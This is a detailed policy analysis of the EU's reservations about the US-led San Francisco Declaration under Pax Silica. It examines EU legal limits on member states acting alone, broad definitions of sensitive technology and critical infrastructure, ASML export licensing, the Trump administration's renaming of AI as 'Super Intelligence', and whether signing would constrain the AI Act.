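EU law limits how far member states can act alone. They must cooperate sincerely with the EU, which includes not undermining a common position. In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the Court of Justice ruled against Sweden for proposing on its own that an international convention restrict the chemical PFOS, when the EU's common strategy was not to propose this yet. A member state that signed the US text while the Commission was still trying to change it might face a similar complaint. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sweden was acting under a binding convention and its proposal could have led to new legal obligations for the whole EU.

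If only some member states sign, EU law stays the same in all 27. A Dutch signature would not change the export control regulation or commit France to anything. The EU's signature would not make each member state a participant in its own right. The practical differences would have three sources.

A government that signs can presumably send its own officials to the five working groups. One that doesn't would have to rely on the Commission to represent its views, which the Commission could do only once the EU has signed. Early recommendations on technology security could then reflect the interests of the member states that were present.

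If an ally cited the declaration, officials in a signatory country might become stricter about licensing a sensitive machine, while officials elsewhere in the EU continued as before. Companies would then face different treatment under the same European regulation.

**American decisions.** Europeans have reason to worry that Washington could give signatories easier access to technology than their neighbours. In January 2025 the Biden administration published export rules for AI chips that put ten EU members in the most trusted group and set limits for the other 17. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect, but Guancha reports that they caused anger and fear that unequal access would disrupt the single market.

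A common EU signature would reduce these risks but not remove them, because governments could still add their own signatures and the United States could make separate arrangements with each of them. It would at least let the Commission take part in the discussion and raise objections there.

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, had none of these complications and signed on the day. Its ministers can sign a non-binding text without a vote in Parliament. As a member state, it had been one of the ten governments that backed the Council against the Commission in the Swiss case, arguing for the safeguard that delayed the EU in November.

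It is hard to show that Britain gained much by signing quickly, though it can take part in the working groups from the beginning, which may prove useful. The EU seems to have influenced the text without signing it. Guancha reports that the Commission had asked for a note explaining the term "Super Intelligence", and the published declaration has a matching footnote.

### After 15 November

According to Guancha, the Financial Times reported on Monday 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were likely to sign that week. Guancha also attributes this expectation to the American side. US officials had an interest in presenting the European absence as a brief delay, so the forecast warrants some caution.

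The forecast was still plausible. The three national governments had already joined Pax Silica and could decide for themselves. The Commission needed permission to sign, which the Council could have granted by written procedure. Its task had also become simpler in one respect, because the draft was still changing on 11 November, but from the 15th the governments had a published text to accept or reject.

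No report has come to light of any of the four signing, but the available coverage from after the forecast week is thin. On 24 November, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine other participants. The same newspaper's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* did so the following day. If all four had signed on schedule, the total would have been 14. But both articles describe the original ceremony, and because they attack the declaration as the work of an exclusive circle, their writers had little reason to check for new members.

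The latest count is a list of ten signatories that Bureaucracy Times published on 3 December. But the article is datelined 17 November, early in the week in question, so it cannot show whether a European government signed on the 18th or later.

On this evidence, the declaration had ten known signatories in early December. It is uncertain whether Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands or the Commission had also signed without announcing it. The three countries would each need only a national decision to sign. There should be some indication before the Commission signs, because the Council would first have to authorise it to sign a non-binding instrument, as it did for the critical minerals memorandum in the spring.

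## Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure: the dispute over definitions

According to Guancha, some EU governments considered the US terms "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" too broad and asked for clearer, more objective criteria. They feared that without such criteria, Washington would have too much discretion over what the terms covered and could press its allies into new technology restrictions in the name of supply chain security.

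### The two definitions

The declaration defines sensitive technologies as those that AI supply chains depend on, including software, know-how and the means of production, and whose theft, illicit transfer or hostile acquisition would give someone a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage, or put national and economic security at risk. Its definition of critical infrastructure similarly lists assets, such as ports, logistics, energy and digital platforms, and dangers, including hostile control and the exposure of data.

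The list of technologies excludes almost nothing, since a data centre needs cooling pipes and accounting software as well as processors. Only the condition about harm can narrow the scope, but the signatories did not specify what counts as "serious" or who decides.

The condition is also wider than some reports suggest. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) (roughly "Nine countries sign agreement to protect AI technologies from China"), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions only a military or intelligence advantage for other states. The declaration adds economic advantage, so many more products meet the condition. For example, a stolen recipe for a better cooling fluid would give a company no military advantage but may give it a large commercial one.

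Infrastructure has no minimum size, so a port could be a fishing harbour or the port of Rotterdam. A "digital platform" could be a cloud service, an online shop or the booking system lorry drivers use at a terminal.

The signatories seem to have postponed choosing specific items. InternetUA reports that the agreement should help countries work out which technologies and facilities are especially sensitive, and that Helberg expects it to help them share information about where they need more suppliers. Postponing the choice is sensible for diplomats, but a government deciding whether to sign has to guess which items will be included.

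It is also unclear whom the signatories want to keep out. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the text neither names China nor lists prohibited suppliers. The founding declaration has a similar gap. NE Global printed a version in which the signatories would protect technology from undue control "by countries or entities of concern", a phrase that American officials use for specific foreign adversaries. The version that governments have published omits that phrase. This wording is more diplomatic but also broader, because a company from a friendly country could have undue control too.

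### How EU law defines the same things

The EU lists dual-use goods in Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821). The list is taken largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement and is hundreds of pages long. It has ten categories, such as electronics, computers and lasers, each divided into the same five groups: equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology (know-how).

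The declaration's list closely matches those five headings, so the Europeans can't be objecting only to its scope. Unlike the declaration, Annex I has detailed entries under each heading, often with measurements.

The entry for lithography machines is a good example of an objective criterion. In early 2023, a machine of the usual type needed a licence if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), or if it could print features of 45 nanometres or less. The entry included a formula for the second test:

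smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which a lens can focus light. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they clearly needed a licence. Its next most advanced machines, called immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. They use light of exactly 193 nanometres, which is not below the entry's 193-nanometre threshold, and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so these machines fell outside the entry.

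That threshold may have been set in the wrong place, but ASML, its customer and a Dutch official would all have calculated the same answer. Officials still need judgement when they decide whether to grant the licence, because they must consider foreign policy, security and how the buyer will use the machine.

For infrastructure, the EU relies more on procedure. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive 2022/2557) defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service, and an essential service as one crucial for vital functions of society, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. This wording is at least as broad as that of the San Francisco Declaration.

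The directive applies to eleven sectors and lists types of organisation in each. National authorities then narrow this down to individual organisations, partly by asking whether an incident there would cause significant disruption. They have to consider the number of users, the other sectors that depend on the service, the severity and duration of the effects, the organisation's market share, the area affected, and whether there are alternatives. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these organisations, and they have to notify each one. Some also set a numerical threshold, and Germany's standard has long been 500,000 people served.

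EU law also gives national officials a good deal of discretion. They can require a licence for an item not listed in Annex I if they believe the buyer may use it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can also control other items for public security reasons. But officials exercise this discretion under published laws, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. The San Francisco Declaration itself provides no such remedy for a company harmed by an ally's reading of it.

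### An ASML machine and its spare parts

American officials have tried for years to influence Dutch decisions on ASML's export licences. In 2018 the Chinese chip maker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine. The Dutch government had granted a licence but let it expire in 2019 after American lobbying, and ASML never delivered the machine.

Immersion machines were harder to deal with because Annex I did not cover them. A factory that exposes each layer of a chip several times can use them to make far more advanced chips than a single exposure allows. After talks with Washington, the Dutch government wrote a national rule covering immersion machines that could align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. The rule took effect in September 2023.

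The Dutch rule did not cover slightly less accurate models. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two of them to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that the models contained American parts. The Netherlands extended its rule to both models in September 2024, which returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government. In late 2025 the EU added more chip-making equipment to Annex I, including some for lithography.

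The San Francisco Declaration would make little difference to these machines, even though its inventory clearly includes them. The Dutch already license them, and Washington's rules on American parts are a stronger tool.

A spare part for an older model is a harder case. Suppose a Chinese factory that makes simple chips for washing machines needs a new motor for a fifteen-year-old ASML machine. The Annex I entry covers specially designed components only for the machines it lists, and this one is too old to be listed, so ASML would normally need no Dutch licence to export the motor.

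Under the declaration, the motor belongs in the inventory because it is part of a means of production. The condition about harm is harder to apply. An ordinary sale is neither theft nor an illicit transfer, so an American official would have to call it a hostile acquisition. A single motor gives China no serious advantage, but a steady supply of parts keeps hundreds of machines running, which the official could argue is a serious advantage. The official is quite likely to argue this, given the proposed American legislation on servicing machines already in China. The Dutch government could reject the argument and let ASML ship the motor.

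### A transformer, a terminal and a cloud service

Large data centres need transformers to reduce the grid's high voltage. Ordinary power transformers are not listed in Annex I, so a German manufacturer can sell them to most of the world without a dual-use licence. Stealing one would offer no obvious military advantage.

A power transformer arguably fits both definitions, since AI depends on it and it is part of an energy system. The dangers are a shortage, since buyers can wait two years or more for a large unit, and tampering with any attached control electronics. If the partners treated transformers as sensitive, they might ask manufacturers to serve customers in friendly countries first, or ask grid operators to avoid Chinese models. Neither request would have much to do with export licences, and the German government could refuse both.

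A container terminal in Rotterdam is much more obviously critical. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the Dutch authorities decide whether its operator is a critical entity. If they decide it is, the operator has to assess its risks, take measures against them and report serious incidents, normally within 24 hours. The directive does not require a change of owner. If a Chinese shipping company wanted to buy a stake in the terminal, the Dutch government could review the purchase under its separate rules on foreign investment. The Commission could give an opinion, but the Dutch government would make the final decision.

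The declaration might lead US officials to make requests about that decision. They already worry about Chinese-made port cranes and Chinese stakes in terminals, and the phrase "hostile control" gives them a way to raise either subject. They could also ask the terminal to adopt the cargo-checking platform that Bureaucracy Times describes in Panama.

Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a cloud provider with at least 250 employees is normally an "essential entity", the category with the strictest supervision. Authorities in the country where the provider has its main establishment supervise it and can fine it for poor security.

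The service would presumably also be a digital platform under the declaration, but the consequences are less clear. Washington might use the broad definition to ask the service's host country to remove Chinese equipment from the provider's data centres. A European government could use it against an American provider, by arguing that a foreign owner's access to European data is the kind of exposure the signatories want to prevent.

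### From broad terms to pressure on allies

The objecting governments argue that broad terms give discretion to whoever applies them, that Washington would use that discretion, and that its allies would come under pressure to follow.

The motor and transformer cases support the claim about discretion, because two honest officials could easily disagree about either. But every signatory can interpret the text, including those that disagree with the United States. The objection therefore depends on Washington having more influence than the others over which interpretation prevails. It probably does, because the United States convened the group and is home to the companies whose chips the other signatories want.

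Washington is also likely to use its influence. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes US policy on AI supply chains as a combination of restrictions, coalition-building and strategic investment. Officials with all three available will naturally use the coalition to support the restrictions. They don't always wait for an agreed definition. In early 2025 President Trump complained of Chinese influence over the Panama Canal, where a Hong Kong company ran two ports. By March the company had agreed in principle to sell its stake in them to a group led by an American investor.

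The Dutch decisions on lithography are the clearest evidence of pressure on an ally. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), Ding Chun, director of the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that Europe might face American "extraterritorial constraints" on chips and AI equipment. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in Europe staying out of Pax Silica. Still, the American claim over two ASML models in 2023 was such a constraint.

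Supporters of the text can reply that a non-binding declaration gives Washington no new power. The Americans also pressured the Dutch over lithography years before Pax Silica existed, so staying out of the declaration would not have prevented that pressure.

They can also defend the breadth of the terms, because technology changes faster than governments can update lists. The 2023 entry for lithography was precise, but it did not cover machines that Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips. If ten governments had tried to agree on a list of technical thresholds in San Francisco, they might still be negotiating, and part of the list would soon be out of date.

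This defence of breadth is only partly convincing. The Dutch government announced its plan for immersion machines in March 2023 and had a detailed rule in force by September, so a precise criterion does not have to take years. Getting many governments to agree takes longer. The signatories could still supplement the broad description with a narrower list that officials update regularly.

The reply about legal power is stronger, but it holds better for some items than for others. The United States already has laws it can use for an advanced ASML machine, so the declaration adds very little there. American export law gives officials much less power over a stake in a Rotterdam terminal or the sale of a German transformer, so they have to rely on persuasion. Their case would be easier to make if the partner had signed a text about shared protection. The European concern about definitions is therefore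 most justified for the ordinary infrastructure and components that nobody used to regard as a security matter.

### The American chip rules of January 2025

Guancha traces part of the European worry to the chip export rules that split the EU in January 2025. The Biden administration announced the rules, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January, a week before it left office. They also covered the most powerful closed AI models, and they divided the world into three groups, commonly called tiers.

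The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, which could import chips with few limits. The partners included ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused chips.

Everyone else was between the two sides, including the other 17 EU members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Most of these 17 are also US allies in NATO.

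The default limit for a country in the middle tier was 790 million units of "total processing performance" up to the end of 2027. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip performs by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI already had around twice as many in one data centre in Memphis.

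Small orders did not count towards the limit, and approved companies had separate allowances. A government could also double its country's limit by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. That offer is the best evidence for the European fear of pressure, because it made access to chips depend directly on following American policy.

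The Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They wanted companies in every member state to be able to buy the chips without limits.

The single market would have suffered practical damage. Goods are supposed to move freely within the EU, so sending processors from Berlin to Warsaw is an ordinary delivery. Under American law, it would have been a re-export from one foreign country to another, and the sender might have needed permission from Washington. A company choosing a site for a large data centre would also have had a reason to prefer Germany to Poland, unrelated to land, electricity or skills.

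Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rules. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing them and told officials not to enforce them. It argued that the rules would have held back American innovation with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The episode supports the European suspicion that Washington will treat friendly countries differently when it controls something they need. But it is weak evidence for the complaint about vague definitions, because the rules were precise, with named countries, numerical limits and a formula for counting chips. Poland's problem was which list it was on, and clearer definitions would not have changed that. The United States also needed neither a declaration nor European consent to write the rules.

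Objective criteria would still be useful in the San Francisco Declaration, since governments could see in advance what they were agreeing to protect. But the precedent suggests that Europeans should care at least as much about who applies the definitions. The negotiators could have dealt with this in one sentence stating that each participant identifies its own sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure under its own law. The signed text offers partial support for this approach, because the signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies. A Dutch official could cite that phrase when an American counterpart asks about a crane or a spare motor.

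## "Super Intelligence" or artificial intelligence: the dispute over a word

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, which the text carried by Times of Oman defines as the goods, software and know-how essential to "SI supply chains". SI stands for Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, while researchers use it for a machine far more capable than any person, which companies still hope to build.

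### The older meaning

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine". It would far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

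The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word with his 2014 book of that title. He defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats the world champion, and neither does a system that merely matches an average office worker at every task.

Campaigners define the word more loosely, but they also mean something more powerful than ordinary AI. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* applies it to technologies that could surpass human intelligence. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told reporters that superintelligence can "by definition" replace every human job, according to Dawn. He was presenting a declaration of 34 principles. One of them, which appears in Stop the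 Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Because of this older meaning, a European minister who signs a promise to secure the supply chains behind "Super Intelligence" could appear to support the project that these campaigners want to stop.

### The American renaming

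Trump announced the change from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that he said "artificial" undersold the technology, called the new name "much more accurate", and hoped other countries would adopt it. Two days later, Euronews' *'Artificial' is out* (2026) reported that he thought "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake", and that the State Department was telling its diplomats to use "SI".

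On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explained that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term in official documents and communications.

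Other uses soon followed. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The White House announced the same day that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science. It concerns using SI to speed up discovery and run experiments autonomously, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Scientists already use AI for both, so here too the term covers existing technology.

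Trump's claim about accuracy is hard to defend. In the name of the field, "artificial" has always meant made by people, not fake. By Bostrom's definition, "Super Intelligence" describes a spam filter much less accurately than "artificial intelligence" does.

The renaming may also have had a political motive. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump rejected international supervision of AI in the same UN speech, which fits this explanation. But the word was an odd choice if the aim was to calm people, since researchers associate superintelligence with the loss of human control.

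The order left existing American legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), but it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The deadline was 28 November, 13 days after the San Francisco ceremony. The signatories may therefore have adopted the word before Washington had defined it in law.

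California's governor opposed the new name, according to *Typos and anger* (Combs, 2026). *La promotion par Trump de la super intelligence peine à convaincre* (Saillofest, 2026) found that only one leader in five had fully adopted it by 12 October. European governments may have objected to the name less than the November dispute implies. IANS tags its Kyoto report with the names of Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy and Poland, which suggests that these six EU members were among the endorsers. If so, they accepted a text about Super Intelligence six weeks before the San Francisco signing, though a science declaration has less to do with regulation than one about economic security.

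### What the AI Act defines

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains no definition of superintelligence. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that:

- operates with some degree of autonomy;
- may adapt after someone starts using it, though it doesn't have to;
- infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

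The definition covers only systems that "infer", so it includes a spam filter that has learned from examples but not a payroll program that only follows rules written by people. It sets no minimum level of intelligence.

Article 3(63) of the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market.

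The closest category to superintelligence in the EU's AI Act is general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Because the Act compares models with each other, officials don't have to decide whether a model is more intelligent than a human.

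Any superintelligent system sold in Europe would almost certainly meet the existing definition of an AI system, so the EU would not need a new legal term to regulate it.

### The Commission's request and the footnote

In the November talks, the Trump administration wanted "Super Intelligence" in the declaration. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understands the term as "artificial intelligence", according to Guancha. It did not insist on removing the American term. The request was consistent with the Commission's wording in June, when it announced its signature of the founding declaration and referred only to AI.

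According to a footnote in the published text, which Guancha quotes in Chinese translation, "Super Intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some participants. Guancha notes that this matches the Commission's request but doesn't mean the two sides have settled all their differences.

Guancha does not name these participants. None of the ten signatories belongs to the EU, so either one of them shared the Commission's preference, or the drafters included the footnote to make it easier for Europeans to sign later. The second explanation seems more likely because American officials expected European signatures within days.

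### One clause under three readings

The word's effect is easiest to see by applying the clause on sensitive technologies to two products: a leading AI processor in a large data centre, and a cheap chip in a factory camera that uses AI to spot cracked bottles.

If Super Intelligence is a synonym for AI, both chips belong to an SI supply chain, because the camera also runs an AI system. Then only the condition about harm can exclude a product. A thief would gain little from the camera chip, so officials should probably leave it out, but they would have to make that case separately for each product.

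If the term refers only to future systems, the clause doesn't cover the camera chip. It probably still covers the processor, since a developer trying to build a superintelligence would need thousands of processors. But nobody knows what else such a machine would require, so one official could conclude that the clause covers nothing yet, and another that it covers any promising new material.

If the term is a political slogan, it would not affect the scope. Officials would decide about both chips from the rest of the text, and would probably reach the same answers as if the term meant AI. But signing would send a different message, because the government would be supporting an American campaign to improve the technology's image, and perhaps also the hostility to regulation that came with it.

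Most of the evidence suggests that "Super Intelligence" (SI) is a synonym for artificial intelligence. The White House presented the order as replacing one name with another, and the founding declaration used "AI" for the same supply chains. One of the five working groups will also deal with the adoption of SI in key industries, which can't adopt technology that doesn't exist yet. On the other hand, the Times of Oman report refers to an "emerging" SI era, which suggests something still to come. The term may also be a slogan, since Trump said he liked how it sounded.

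But journalists interpreted the term in different ways. Radar Digital translated it as "artificial intelligence", while Bureaucracy Times wrote "advanced artificial intelligence", a narrower term that would probably exclude the bottle camera.

By equating Super Intelligence with AI, the Commission gave up a possible argument for a narrower text. EU governments had complained that the definition of sensitive technologies was too broad, yet this reading brings in the supply chain of every AI system, down to the camera. Any recommendations from the working group on pro-innovation policy would also apply to all the AI that the EU regulates, not only to future systems. The familiar term was probably still the better choice, because a text about future systems only would have been even harder to apply and would have looked like support for building them.

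### Could the declaration affect the AI Act?

According to Guancha, the European concern is that a new international document that defines the technology differently from existing EU law could make it unclear how that law applies. The article doesn't attribute this argument to a particular official.

The risk in court is very small. Article 3 is part of a binding regulation, which only EU legislation can change. Judges must, as far as possible, interpret EU law consistently with international agreements that bind the EU, but the San Francisco Declaration is not binding.

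A non-binding text can have legal effects if EU law refers to it. In *Germany v Council* (2014), the Court of Justice considered non-binding recommendations on winemaking from an international organisation that the EU had not joined. EU wine legislation relied on the recommendations, so the court found that they could decisively influence the legislation's content. The AI Act does not refer to Pax Silica in this way.

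Companies couldn't use the new name to escape the Act either. If an American firm sold its chatbot in Germany as an "SI assistant", regulators would look at how the product works. It infers from a user's question how to generate an answer, so it would still be an AI system under the Act. The new name is more likely to complicate paperwork. Dickey describes the order as a terminology challenge for the people who run AI governance programmes, and a European supplier to a US agency might have to write "SI" in some documents and "AI" in others.

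A better reason for caution is that non-binding vocabulary has already influenced the AI Act, though only because lawmakers chose to adopt it. EU lawmakers based Article 3(1) closely on a definition that the OECD had revised in November 2023, and the OECD recommendation containing it is not legally binding. In the Act's introductory text, they explained that they wanted to stay close to the work of international organisations, partly for legal certainty. An earlier version of the OECD's wording also resembles the definition of AI in American federal law.

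The same thing could happen with Super Intelligence if enough governments adopted the term and agreed on a meaning. That would take years, and the European Parliament and the Council would have to approve any change to the Act. American law could change sooner. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* treats Trump's order as a sign of possible federal legislation. If Congress replaced the current definition with a narrower one, companies would face a real difference between the two legal systems that a European footnote could not remove.

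### A footnote for some participants

Diplomats often use footnotes so they can sign a text without agreeing on a name. Since 2012, for example, Kosovo has appeared in many European documents with a note stating that the name does not prejudge positions on its status. This lets Serbia and Kosovo attend the same meeting without settling whether Kosovo is a state.

The San Francisco footnote is different because the disputed word helps determine what the signatories promised to protect. Participants who rely on the footnote take that to be the supply chains of AI, while the others have no definition of the word from the footnote. In practice they may all mean the same thing, since the American order was supposed to replace one term with another.

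If the science adviser's definition covered only the most powerful models, the United States could treat the bottle camera as irrelevant to the declaration, while a government relying on the footnote would still have included the camera's supply chain. The more cautious participants would then have made a broader promise than the United States. A note stating that all participants took the term to mean artificial intelligence would have prevented this, but Washington would have had to use the old name alongside the new one in its own text, seven weeks after ordering its officials to replace it.

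## Regulatory autonomy: whether signing limits European AI law

The EU has regulatory autonomy over AI if, without US permission, its lawmakers can require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and its officials can fine those that refuse. Euronews listed risks to this autonomy among the European objections of November 2026. A government can lose it in three ways.

A country can limit its regulatory autonomy by accepting a legal obligation. Norway, for example, is not an EU member, but a treaty requires it to adopt most of the EU's single-market law, on which Norwegian ministers have no vote.

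A government can give in to political pressure when a benefit is at stake. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a Canadian tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

The EU's rules can also gradually converge with those of its partners as officials meet in joint working groups. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on banking standards, has no legal power over any country, yet the EU has written most of the committee's standards into law.

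The San Francisco Declaration creates no legal obligation, so the European objection has to rest on pressure or convergence.

### What Washington wants from partners

The United States has taken an interest in its partners' rules since Pax Silica was launched. The December 2025 summit ended with a call for participants to align their industrial policies and regulatory frameworks, according to Philippine Daily Mirror's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*. A month later, when the EU was still not a member, Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with Europe over software and AI, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. In the same article, Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, concluded that Washington was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify for membership.

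Hess's conclusion now looks too strong, because the EU joined in June with the AI Act still in place. But Helberg still told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November the San Francisco signatories proposed a working group on pro-innovation policy, one of five groups that Times of Oman describes as a way for governments to coordinate their policies.

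The administration has also attacked European rules directly, calling EU regulation of social media and AI "foreign censorship", according to the International Bar Association's *Defending democracy*. On 19 November, four days after the San Francisco signing, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His own approach relies more on promises. In September the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House pledge with no legal force, while in Europe the same companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

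Taken literally, Trump's statement condemns the AI Act, but he was speaking for the United States, not for Pax Silica. Some Pax Silica members have their own AI laws. South Korea signed the founding declaration in December 2025, and its broad AI law took effect the following month.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The AI Opportunity Statement of 25 June 2026 is the Pax Silica text that deals most directly with regulation. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text under its formal title, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Under the heading of pro-innovation regulation, the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies, workers and citizens can test and use "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan joint research on energy and minerals, easier flows of venture capital, wider access to computing power, and joint exports of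 AI technology to other countries.

MLex summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, and Helberg presented it similarly. The text is milder, since the signatories neither mention strict regulation nor promise to repeal or avoid any particular rule.

They don't define "pro-growth" either, so officials who disagree about whether the AI Act is pro-growth could both sign the statement. An EU official could argue that the Act already qualifies, because Article 1 lists support for innovation among its aims and the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out a system under official supervision before selling it. An American official might reply that requiring months of paperwork for a hiring program is the opposite of pro-growth.

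Thirty-five governments signed, including at least two EU members, Estonia and Italy. Ambassador Francesco Varricchio signed for Italy in Washington, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that Italy joined Pax Silica itself but omits Italy from its list of main signatories, so this is probably a confusion of the two texts.

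The EU as a whole probably did not sign the joint statement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all members of Pax Silica signed, which would include the EU, but the article mistakes all 35 signatories for members. The European Commission announced that day only that it had signed the founding declaration. It would have needed separate permission from the Council to sign a second non-binding text, and there is no sign that it asked. Some doubt remains because Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to 35 "countries and regions", a phrase that could cover the EU, although Japan often uses it to include Taiwan.

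Italy and Estonia cannot loosen the AI Act at home, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. But they vote in the Council when the EU amends it, and American diplomats could then remind them of what they signed.

### What the AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. The Act bans a few practices completely, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Its longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems. These include programs that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must:

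- assess the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them;
- check that the training data are suitable, and look for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before selling the system.

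After the sale, the provider has to monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

Providers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

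The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates below come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
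| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first group of high-risk duties therefore starts 16 months late. The Act's transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine, took effect on 2 August 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* noted.

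### Who wanted the delay

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, mainly because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would need to follow. The proposal came more than three weeks before Pax Silica's founding summit, so the alliance cannot have been the original cause of the delay.

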